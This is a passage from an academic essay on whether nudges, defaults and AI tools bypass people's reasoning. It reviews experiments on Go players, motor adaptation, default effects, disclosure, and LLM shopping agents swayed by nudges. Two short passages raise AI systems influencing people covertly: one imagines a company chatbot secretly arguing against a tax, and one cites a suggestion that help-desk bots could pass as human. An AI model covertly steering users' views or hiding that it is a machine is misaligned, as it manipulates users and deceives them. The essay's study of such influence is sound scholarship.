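with the program estimating both chances. The average gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell clearly once the tools arrived, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game.

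Players doing military service were a useful comparison group because they had little access to the new programs. Their gap didn't shrink. The gap of players outside the military fell relative to theirs by a statistically insignificant 0.08 percentage points between AlphaGo's victory and the open-source release, and by 0.28 points after the release. Military service had made no significant difference to the gap before AlphaGo, so service itself probably doesn't explain the result.

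Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players improved once they could observe the program's "reasoning processes" and not just its actions. They have good evidence that access to the tools mattered, but weaker evidence about why. The tools don't give reasons; they show that one move leads to a higher chance of winning than another, and the player still has to work out why. The tools also supplied many more examples, since players could ask for the program's move in any position, including those from their own lost games. A group of players with unlimited access to the program's moves but no probabilities or alternatives would show whether the analysis added anything. The tools did let players try the move they would have preferred and see how the program countered it, which is closer to disputing the program's choice than anything they could do with a record of AlphaGo's games.

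Comparisons over time are also open to other explanations. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began rising after 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. It reflects style rather than quality, but the early rise suggests that professional Go was already changing before AlphaGo appeared.

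Players may also simply have memorised good moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves from around the time an AI program became public. They found that players' moves got better and matched the program's suggestions more often. Understanding, copying or both could explain this.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for improvement where copying the program's moves wouldn't help. About 60 percent of the 5.8 million moves they studied from 1950 to 2021 differed from the program's best move, and the quality of these moves also rose after 2016–2017. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though nearly every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. Players also got better at responding when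 an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, a situation in which memorised sequences alone would not have given them an answer.

Players had therefore learned something they could use in new situations. They may have learned to spot promising moves without learning a principle they could put into words, but Levy would count well-trained perception as responding to reasons. The test works the same way whether people learned from moves, numbers or sentences, which makes it more useful than counting how often they followed the machine's recommendations.

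### How to tell reasoning from compliance

A chess experiment shows that compliance can be misleading. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave people chess puzzles and recommended the right move when they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got the recommendation with an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

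| Explanation | Average score with help | Average score without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The scores combine speed and accuracy. While the help lasted, the group with empty explanations did best. After it ended, that group did significantly worse than the group with informative explanations, whose scores held up. Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, so asking people how they liked the teaching wouldn't have revealed the gap in unaided scores. The study doesn't establish that informative explanations teach better than no explanations, because the difference between those two groups wasn't significant. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded many unfinished or careless attempts from the unaided part.

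Researchers could test the table carriers in a similar way, by changing the facts that make the robot's plan a good one.

| What the experimenter does next | Someone who switched because the robot couldn't see the door | Someone who merely complied |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the robot now has a rear camera as well | Feels free to go back to the other way | Keeps to the robot's way |
| Brings in a silent robot whose only camera is on its back | Turns the table so that the back faces the door | Repeats the old arrangement |
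| Has the first robot ask for a turn that hides the door from it | Hesitates or objects | Turns the table |

The experiment would also need to separate speech from force. Some people should hear the command while the table moves freely, and others should find the table stuck but receive no spoken or written message. Another group should be told about the camera. Similar comparisons are now possible in Go and chess, since models can explain their moves in English (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Players could study the same moves with and without the explanations and then play unaided.

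Even then, people who had encountered only a stuck table would probably fail these tests because they had never learned about the camera, not because the robot had bypassed their reasoning. To test for bypassing, the experimenter should tell everyone beforehand where the camera is and what it needs to see. The robot should then push for the wrong arrangement by blocking the table's movement for some people and giving others a command. If people who can explain why the arrangement is wrong follow the command but resist the block, the command is more likely than the block to have bypassed their reasoning.

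## Experiments that separate deliberate from automatic adaptation

Telling table carriers that the robot now has a second camera could show whether they had learned a reason for their habit, but not whether a deliberate or an automatic process had produced it. Researchers who study how people learn movements have come closest to measuring that. In some of their tasks, they can separately estimate how many degrees the hand turns through deliberate change and how many through automatic change.

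### A strategy that stopped working

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, had 18 people turn their wrists to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart in a circle. The researchers then made the cursor travel 45 degrees anticlockwise of where the hand was pointing.

One group made two movements, missed both times, and were then told what was wrong and to correct for it by aiming at the next target clockwise. Their errors immediately fell to almost nothing. But as they continued, the cursor drifted away from the target they wanted to hit and towards the one they were aiming at. In interviews afterwards, they all described frustration at getting worse, and none of them understood what kind of error they had been making.

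Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the drift to a prediction that the brain makes with every movement. When someone aims at the neighbouring target, the brain predicts that the cursor will go there, but it lands 45 degrees away. Even though this is where the person wants it to land, the mismatch drives a gradual correction that turns the hand further clockwise.

A second group faced the same rotation without a strategy. Over the first 24 movements, the two groups adapted at about the same rate, although the strategy group had no need to adapt. The second group eventually learned more of the rotation, 70 percent compared with 42 percent. When the researchers switched the rotation off and told the strategy group so, that group still missed at first by an average of 18.5 degrees in the opposite direction. The strategy alone doesn't explain this error, because the same people could go back to normal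 within one movement after aiming at the neighbouring target with no rotation.

### Asking people where they are aiming

In that experiment, the researchers had to infer the automatic part from people's errors. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, measured the deliberate part by asking about it. Sixty students reached for targets under a 45-degree rotation that nobody had told them about. Half of them saw a ring of 63 numbers around the target, and before each reach they said which number they planned to reach towards. If we count clockwise angles as positive and put the target at 0,

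cursor = aim + automatic correction − rotation

The researchers knew the rotation, the stated aim and where the cursor went, so they could calculate the automatic correction by subtraction. The table uses an invented correction of 15 degrees to show how the formula accounts for the drift in the earlier experiment.

| Situation | Aim | Automatic correction | Rotation | Where the cursor lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
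| The person has just learned the strategy | 45° | 0° | 45° | 0°, on the target |
| The person keeps the same aim for many movements | 45° | 15° | 45° | 15° towards the neighbouring target |
| The person moves the aim back | 30° | 15° | 45° | 0°, on the target |
| The rotation is off and the person aims at the target | 0° | 15° | 0° | 15° past the target |

The students' stated aims changed by large amounts at first and smaller amounts later, and were more likely to change after a miss. The automatic correction built up slowly. In the last eight of 320 reaches, it averaged about 26 degrees for students who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach and 34 degrees for those who saw it throughout. To hit the target, the students had to make up the remaining 19 or 11 degrees by deliberate aiming, so both processes contributed to the same movement.

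As a check, Taylor and colleagues then removed the cursor and the rotation and asked everyone to aim straight at the target. The hands of the students who had reported their aims were still off by 21.5 and 25.8 degrees. This is somewhat less than the calculated corrections, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the correction fading during a short break and during reaches without a cursor. But the two measures were only weakly correlated across students (0.36), so the subtraction is more informative about groups than about individuals. The method also seems to affect what it measures. In the first eight reaches, students who reported their aims changed direction by 11 or 12 degrees and the others by 5 to 7, apparently because either the question or the ring of numbers helped those who reported.

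Later work makes the automatic process look less dominant than it did in 2006. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011) concludes that automatic learning can override a strategy under certain conditions, but that people can also use a strategy to restore their performance when automatic learning goes wrong, as in the table's third row. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (Wilterson and Taylor, 2021) found that automatic learning still levelled off when people practised for five consecutive days. Mazzoni and Krakauer had concluded that automatic learning doesn't depend on strategy at all, whereas *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that the two compete because both learn from the same errors.

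### Why the method doesn't extend to choosing a side

These experiments are still the clearest evidence that people can adapt without reasoning. The strategy group knew about the rotation and had good reason not to correct their movements, but they did so anyway and couldn't say afterwards what they had done. The same may be true of the people who learned to control Tian and colleagues' robot arm without feeling that they had improved. Asking them before each movement where they meant to point would show how much of their learning was deliberate.

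However, the automatic process only brought the cursor closer to whichever target people had decided to aim at. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (2022) compares the two processes to a skipper who deliberately sets the sails to reach a heading, then holds it by responding, without thinking, to small changes in the tension of a rope. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, a philosophy paper on these experiments, describes the deliberate part as practical reasoning about the task that leads to a conscious intention.

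In the kitchen, passing on the left is a plan, and the cook carries it out by moving her arm along a particular path. If the robot tugged each plate slightly to one side as it took hold, her arm would probably start to compensate before she noticed. She would be adapting without reasoning, but this wouldn't change which side of her body she passes the plate on.

When a student aims at 19 degrees and reaches to 45, subtracting the aim from the reach leaves 26 degrees to explain. Subtraction can't find the automatic part of the cook's choice, because if she says "left" and passes on the left, her answer and her action match whether she thought about the pans or "left" was simply the first thing that came to mind. To study choices between plans, researchers have had to interfere with deliberation and see whether the influence changes.

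### Defaults for people with something else on their minds

If a default works because people don't think carefully about it, it might work better when thinking is harder. Van Gestel and colleagues (2020), in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, asked 840 British adults to imagine renting a new apartment and choose from 14 green amenities, each adding £2 to £8 to the monthly rent. For half of them, all 14 were already selected. While choosing, everyone had to remember a pattern of either four dots in a line or five scattered dots, which was much harder.

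People chose an average of 11.75 amenities when all were preselected and 5.60 when none were. The harder pattern made no difference, and among people who saw the preselected list, the researchers could rule out anything more than a small effect.

A second experiment, with 372 people, encouraged deliberation instead. Half were told to think carefully and to expect to give at least three reasons for their choices. The researchers predicted this would weaken the default's effect, but they found no significant weakening. Among people told to deliberate, the default still roughly doubled the number of amenities chosen. These people chose about one amenity fewer than the others whether or not the amenities were preselected, so the instruction did make them think, perhaps about the rent.

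In *Nudgeability*, De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) review similar results for other nudges. Moving food closer, for example, works about as well on people whose memory is occupied as on anyone else. They suggest that such findings could reduce worries about manipulation, because people with less mental capacity to spare are not especially easy to nudge. This eases a concern about fairness but doesn't settle whether nudges bypass reasoning. Van Gestel and colleagues explain their own result by saying that people rely on automatic processes unless they make an effort to do otherwise. If so, the dots did not interrupt deliberation because people were not deliberating. But the result would also be the same if people took the default as a recommendation, provided that doing so needs little memory.

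People with a lot to remember may also follow bad defaults. In *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges on Decision‐Making*, Erfanian, Meunier and Gajewski (2026) gave people an auditing task while they remembered dots. The load alone only slowed them down. Under load, a default made them more accurate if it pointed to the most probable answer and less accurate if it didn't. They evidently didn't filter out bad defaults reliably, though someone who assumes a competent person set up the auditing form has some reason to follow its default.

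### Two seconds to decide

Hurrying people produced a different result in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021). White and colleagues gave people a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity. In two of the experiments, with 119 and 222 participants, the donation was imaginary, and people had either two seconds or as long as they liked to decide.

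| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds, first experiment | 73% | 31% |
| No limit, first experiment | 50% | 57% |
| Two seconds, second experiment | 86% | 32% |
| No limit, second experiment | 74% | 57% |

Without a time limit, neither difference was statistically significant. White and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the effect of time because nobody in them was really in a hurry. In one, the quick deciders took about 20 seconds. In another, the researchers advised some people to spend at least a minute, but both groups took close to five minutes. In a further experiment with 637 people, White and colleagues found that short limits strengthened the default even for people who didn't know about the limit.

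This is weaker evidence than it looks that defaults depend on a lack of deliberation, because participants may have run out of time to click. They read about the charity and the default on an earlier page, and described the choice in their own words before the two seconds began, so they had already had time to deliberate. In the second experiment, people with the short limit took two seconds on average, which suggests that many ran out of time. They would then have received the default whatever they were thinking. White and colleagues mention this possibility. Requiring a click for either answer, and discarding trials without a click, would separate people who accepted the default from people who were too slow to refuse it.

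A default's influence seems to depend more on what people think about than on how long they have to think. The review by de Ridder and colleagues describes experiments in which extra time left a default as strong as before, but stating one's preferences before choosing weakened it. In another study, the default stopped working when people had to list good points of the option that wasn't preselected. These results suggest that people may be able to reason their way past a default, but that telling them to think carefully may not be enough, since someone looking at a preselected list may think mostly about the merits of what is already on it.

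### Shopping programs that reason more

With a language model, researchers can do something like switching deliberation on and off, which is impossible with a person. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 software agents to a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with step-by-step reasoning either disabled or set to high. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. Some versions of the shop preselected one product in each pair, and others labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so that an agent unaffected by the nudge would choose the promoted one half the time.

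| What the shop did | Chose the promoted product, reasoning off | Chose it, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected it | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning weakened the effect of the default and strengthened the effect of the label. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects influence without making agents more robust. But the label is evidence about quality. The agents were told to pick the product they preferred, and they couldn't know that the researchers had assigned the labels without regard to quality. The default, a ticked box with no explanation, is much weaker evidence. An agent that gives more weight to the label and less to the default is responding to reasons roughly as we should want.

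The study suggests that thinking more doesn't necessarily make people harder to influence. An influence that works through information may become stronger when its target pays more attention, so it is risky to judge whether an influence bypasses reasoning by whether deliberation weakens it.

But we can't infer how people behave from these percentages. The researchers checked the reasoning setting with a letter-counting task, on which it raised accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 percent. This shows that the setting helps with careful counting, not that a model without it resembles a person acting on impulse. In the human experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, both nudges worked, but whether people enjoyed effortful thinking made only a small, inconsistent difference. The models also differed widely. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning cut the default's success from 84 percent to 48 percent,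 about chance, while the label's effect strengthened mainly in the smaller models.

Agents also tend to respond to nudges much more strongly than people do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared 17 models with 30 people in another online shop. Nudges such as "best seller" changed people's choices by about 10 percentage points, and the agents were often three to ten times as sensitive as people to nudges, prices, ratings and product order. The agents had to write out their thinking before every action, so a lack of explicit reasoning can't explain the difference.

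### Automatic processes that track reasons

Suppose a better experiment showed that a default works automatically. If bypassing means that deliberation contributes nothing, this would show that the default bypasses the person's reasoning. On the other readings, we would still need to know whether she could notice the influence, what the automatic process responds to, and whether it leads her away from what she has reason to do. These experiments are compatible with Levy's view that automatic processes can respond to reasons. *The Dual Process model* (2025) describes a similar view held by some psychologists, a revised account on which quick, intuitive judgments can be correct and logical without help from slower thinking.

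The rotation experiments show that the readings can lead to different conclusions. The same kind of automatic correction helped the group without a strategy hit the target and made the group with a strategy miss it. The correction was equally automatic in both groups, but only the strategy group ended up doing worse by its own standards. People can also deliberate and still accept something they would not have chosen on their own. Someone who has to give three reasons for keeping preselected solar lights can probably think of three, even if she would never have asked for the lights.

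To find out whether an automatic process tracks reasons, researchers would have to change the reasons while people are too busy to deliberate. They could repeat the apartment experiment, but tell some people beforehand that an energy adviser had preselected the amenities and others that a software fault had. If people with the difficult dot pattern followed the adviser's selection more than the accidental one, they would be taking account of the selection's source without much spare memory. If only people with the easy pattern did so, taking account of the source would seem to require deliberation.

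A similar test would work for the cook once passing on the left has become a habit. She could count orders aloud as the hot pans start coming out on the left, where she can see them. If she changes sides without losing count, her habit still responds to the heat. If she changes only after she stops counting, she probably needed to think about the pans first.

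## What happens when people are told, and what they say about it

An experimenter could keep the cook from thinking about the plates by having her count orders aloud, or could instead tell her why they are on the left. If the stack works only because she doesn't notice its effect on her, the explanation should stop it from working. The philosopher Luc Bovens made a similar prediction in 2009, writing that such techniques "typically work best in the dark".

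De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate three kinds of facts the experimenter could tell her, about the surroundings, their effects and whoever arranged them. In the kitchen, the plates are on the left, having them there makes the cook more likely to pass on the left, and somebody may have put them there for that purpose. She can see where the plates are, but she may not know the rest.

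### Defaults that people know about

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested disclosure in end-of-life decisions. They asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of *The New York Times* to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments someone would want if they were dying and too ill to say. People first chose an overall goal, such as living as long as possible or relieving pain. They then accepted or refused each of five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, or left the decision to someone else. Some forms had the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and others had the answers that favoured comfort. To change an answer, people had to tick another box and initial it.

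Some participants learned about the defaults before they started, and the rest after they finished. The message explained what a default is and that another group's form had the opposite answers ticked. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked in advance. The table shows the average refusal rate across the five treatments.

| When people answered | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Difference |
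|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default's effect was about two-fifths smaller with a warning, but it didn't disappear. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults may not depend on deceit. The warning was fairly mild, though, since it didn't mention that defaults tend to change people's answers. Among people who had read the warning, the effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment for which it was significant.

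This experiment comes close to telling shoppers that a shelf was arranged at random. Someone who knows that another group got the opposite default has little reason to treat her own as a recommendation. Levy's account therefore doesn't easily explain the effect that remained after the warning, though some of the effect that disappeared may have come from people taking the default as advice. Saving effort could explain why people left the first form alone, but on the second form every answer took the same effort. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have led people to think about the choice in a way that supported it, that people wanted to be consistent, or that they couldn't be bothered to reconsider.

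The default didn't affect people's overall goals. Between 76 and 82 percent chose comfort, whichever form they had. Of the people who got the life-prolonging form without a warning, 78 percent chose comfort, but the group then refused only 30 percent of the treatments. The default moved people's answers away from the goal most of them had just stated. This is some evidence that it made them respond worse to their own reasons, though someone who puts comfort first can accept dialysis without contradicting that goal.

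Those choices were hypothetical, but Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used real money in the 2016 version of *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and invited them to donate some of it to a fund that buys and cancels European carbon permits. One group typed in an amount. The others saw a button for donating the default amount, €8, and another for choosing a different amount. Some of them also saw a message about the default.

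| What the screen showed | Average donation | Donated exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default of €8 | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default, and a note that it might influence the decision | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, and a note that it was there to encourage higher donations | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default and both notes | €2.85 | 17% |

The four groups with a default didn't differ significantly. But each had only 39 to 46 students, and with the note about influence, the extra giving was about half as large, €0.82 instead of €1.57. An experiment of this size is too small to reliably distinguish a real drop like that from chance. Bruns and colleagues conclude in their 2018 published version, for which a later meta-analysis lists larger samples, that none of the messages significantly changed the default's effect.

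The researchers had expected the note about influence to provoke reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom by resisting pressure. In the 2016 data, students who read the note reported no more anger or sense of threat to their freedom than students who saw only the default. Students generally prone to reactance didn't respond differently to the messages either.

### How far the result holds up

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the experiments that followed. Among those that used defaults and real consequences, disclosure clearly weakened the default in only one. In that experiment, by Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent when a message disclosed the default. In several others, at least one wording of the disclosure made people more likely to go along with the default.

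Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications covering 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared in an analysis of the studies that also had a group without any nudge, and estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 0.40 depending on the correction for publication bias. About 88 percent of the results concerned defaults, and nearly all came from laboratory or online studies with little at stake.

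People may also have learned less from disclosure than researchers assumed. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the message's content. In a 2012 study by Dhingra and colleagues, 71 percent of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. The "transparent" and "hidden" groups may therefore have known much the same things.

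Some messages also asked for help, including one in which people read that by going along, "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work and pay, which gave them a reason to be agreeable. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel found in 2020 that a disclosure message without the default influenced people at least as much as the default did. A disclosure that asks for help adds a request to the nudge, so the combined effect doesn't isolate how people respond to knowing about the default.

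Disclosure can't weaken a nudge that has no effect. University of Kassel's *Nudges for Climate?* (2026) reports an analysis by Adam Hardaker and colleagues of attempts to make households greener without incentives. The data favoured an average effect of zero, although some interventions might work. In one of the studies Michaelsen reviews, disclosure didn't change the effect of messages encouraging vaccination, but those messages hadn't increased people's intentions to get vaccinated.

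Bovens's prediction still looks wrong for most defaults when little is at stake. But this doesn't show whether the people who knew about a default and went along with it were reasoning. They may have thought about it and agreed. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, suggests that disclosure can strengthen a default by making its recommendation clearer. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who enrols everyone in a pension scheme and explains that this is meant to increase their savings. Employees who think it over may find that the scheme suits them, or may trust the employer's judgment, and the explanation then makes them less likely to opt out.

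But people may also know about an influence and be unable to correct for it. Someone who learns that defaults affect choices still doesn't know how much a particular default has affected her own. Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants knew about the rotation but kept missing the target. An influence that persists after a person knows about it is no better for her reasoning than one she never noticed, and it may be worse, because she can't reason her way out of it.

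Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling some employees that the pension default is there to raise their savings and others that the pension company pays the employer a commission. Employees who are reasoning about the default should opt out more often when they hear about the commission. If the same share stays in the default in both groups, and employees remember what they read, the default probably doesn't work as a recommendation.

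### Learning that a partner is a machine

Telling people who was steering them had a much clearer effect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but that the advantage disappeared when people knew they were dealing with a bot. People remained biased against bots even as they experienced the bots' cooperative behaviour. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human-Machine Interactions*, suggests that bot-run help desks might work faster if the bots could pass for humans.

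Participants who were told that their partner was a bot didn't learn how it got people to cooperate or what it was trying to achieve. The results therefore don't show that the bots' influence depended on hiding their method. Loewenstein and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned how their form worked but nothing new about who had designed it.

Knowing that a partner is a bot can change what someone has reason to do, even if its moves stay the same. A person might think she owes fairness to people and not to programs, in which case hiding that her partner is a bot keeps a relevant fact from her. She might instead predict that a bot will be a bad partner, but the bots' behaviour should have corrected that prediction. Since it apparently didn't, the disclosure may have made people respond worse to the evidence.

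The cook has always known that her partner is a robot, so telling her that would add nothing. To judge its moves, she would need to be told that it scores left-hand handovers more highly, which she doesn't know. An experiment on cooperation could tell some people that their partner is a bot, others what strategy it follows, others both, and others neither. If people who were told the strategy cooperated as much as people who were told nothing, the bots' success wouldn't depend on hiding how they work.

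### Words with a hidden purpose

People can also hide the purpose of their words. Suppose a company offers a chatbot for everyday questions and, without telling users, has it argue against a new tax whenever the subject comes up.

Users can read everything the chatbot writes, so only its purpose is hidden. On the hidden-influence account, its arguments are still more like the stack of plates than ordinary advice, because influence can be hidden even when it is put into words.

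It doesn't follow that the secrecy makes the arguments more persuasive. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same arguments and tell only one group that the chatbot was trying to change their minds. The people who knew its purpose would have a reason to look for evidence the chatbot had left out.

### Resisting an influence without knowing about it

One common argument for disclosure is that people can't easily resist an influence unless they can become aware of it. If acceptable nudges must be easy to resist, and people can become aware of a nudge only when it is transparent, then acceptable nudges must be transparent. Yashar Saghai's influential account of resistance includes this awareness condition, since it holds that a person can easily resist a nudge only if she can, without much effort, notice the pressure and inhibit the response it triggers.

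De Marco and Douglas reject the condition with a story about a chief executive, Giovanni, who wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks. He has the cafeteria put the snacks at eye level and doesn't tell the office staff why. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for something healthier and takes it. It never occurs to him that the placement could affect anyone's choice. De Marco and Douglas say that he has easily resisted the nudge.

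Someone might object that Jacob felt no pull and so had nothing to resist. The paper therefore adds Liliana, who is on a diet and finds the snacks tempting, partly because of where they are. She reminds herself why she is dieting, leaves the snacks and pays for her meal, overcoming the pull without knowing where it came from.

De Marco and Douglas propose that someone resists a nudge if they intentionally act contrary to what it is meant to get them to do. Resistance could instead mean intending to defy the nudge, which requires knowing about it, but they argue that resistance in this sense wouldn't matter much morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts salad at eye level, and a diner who would always have chosen pudding deliberates as usual and easily takes the pudding. If she couldn't have spotted the nudge, she couldn't have intended to defy it, but that hardly makes the nudge a serious threat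 to her.

The argument refutes the claim that people must be able to notice an influence to resist it. It is less reassuring about bypassing, because Jacob and Liliana both had firm goals before they reached the counter. Someone with no particular view about snacks might take the nearest one without feeling any temptation she could examine. An influence that is easy to resist for anyone who wants to can therefore still decide the matter for people who haven't thought about it. The advance directives fit this pattern, since the defaults left people's overall goals unchanged but altered their answers about particular treatments, on which many probably had no settled opinion.

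Telling people how a partner is steering them doesn't guarantee that they can resist it either. Even if the robot in version (a) explained its whole scoring system to the cook, it would still refuse her plates on the right.

De Marco and Douglas take no position on other arguments for transparency, such as that it makes people who nudge accountable. Liliana can leave the snacks on the shelf, but she can't complain about a scheme she has never heard of or ask Giovanni to justify it. Someone might also hold that people are entitled to know who is influencing them. In a comment on the bot experiment, published by Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hopes that "we default to a right to know in most situations". Such a right doesn't depend on whether disclosure changes anyone's behaviour, so none of these experiments could refute it, and a violation by Giovanni wouldn't show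 that he had bypassed his employees' reasoning.

### What people prefer and how free they feel

In surveys that describe nudges, people generally find open ones more acceptable than covert ones. Michaelsen's review lists six surveys with this result, including one by Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013). In another, by Jung and Mellers (2016), people supported telling employees about the benefits of a basic medical plan more than enrolling them in it by default.

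Respondents may prefer information to automatic enrolment because it leaves the reasoning to the employee, or because the two differ in other ways. For example, a default signs up people who never read their mail, and respondents may like or dislike that for its own sake. Michaelsen points out that most of these surveys compare different kinds of nudge, so they can't isolate how much people value openness. A better survey would describe the same default with and without a disclosure.

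People who experience a default themselves seem less bothered by secrecy. Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström (2021) and Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder (2020, 2021) measured how people felt after choosing, and found that disclosing the default changed neither their sense of autonomy nor their satisfaction. In one of Michaelsen and colleagues' studies, disclosure made the default seem slightly more pressuring or manipulative, but in another it made no difference. *Being transparent about personalization* (2025) also found that disclosing digital nudges towards healthier food didn't affect how autonomous people felt.

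These results are compatible with the surveys, because someone can object to covert defaults in general and still feel free when leaving a box ticked. Survey respondents judged policies that might apply to anyone, often on important matters such as health insurance or organ donation. People in the experiments described how a single choice had felt, usually one about a small donation or a few extra survey questions.

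The timing of disclosure also seems to matter. People who were told about a default beforehand generally didn't think worse of whoever had set it, but in some studies, including one by Michaelsen and colleagues, people who found out afterwards did. They had already made their choice by then, so their resentment doesn't show whether they had reasoned well when making it.

People's reports of how autonomous they felt are reasonable evidence about pressure, because someone who says she felt pushed has probably noticed a push. They are much weaker evidence about bypassing, partly because people can't report an influence they never noticed. Gorin's Professor Beth might feel entirely free after the psychologists have changed her, since her new enthusiasm for work seems to be her own. The cook who gives in to nagging feels pressured, even though she has weighed the matter.

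People's accounts of their own part in a decision can also change quickly. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, showed ten people an analysis of who had introduced each goal and requirement in their conversations with an AI model. The participants' ratings of how much they and the AI had contributed shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the original ratings were poorly calibrated, but the participants may instead have deferred to a detailed analysis that looked authoritative. Either way, at least one of their two ratings must have been quite inaccurate, even though both were sincere.

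Researchers could test whether felt autonomy is related to how a default works by giving people the advance directive twice, some weeks apart, first with nothing ticked and then with a default. Another group would get blank forms both times, to show how often people change their answers anyway. The researchers would then ask everyone how free they had felt and why they had answered as they did. If people whose answers moved towards the default felt just as free as those whose answers stayed the same, feeling free would be no sign that the default had not influenced their decision.
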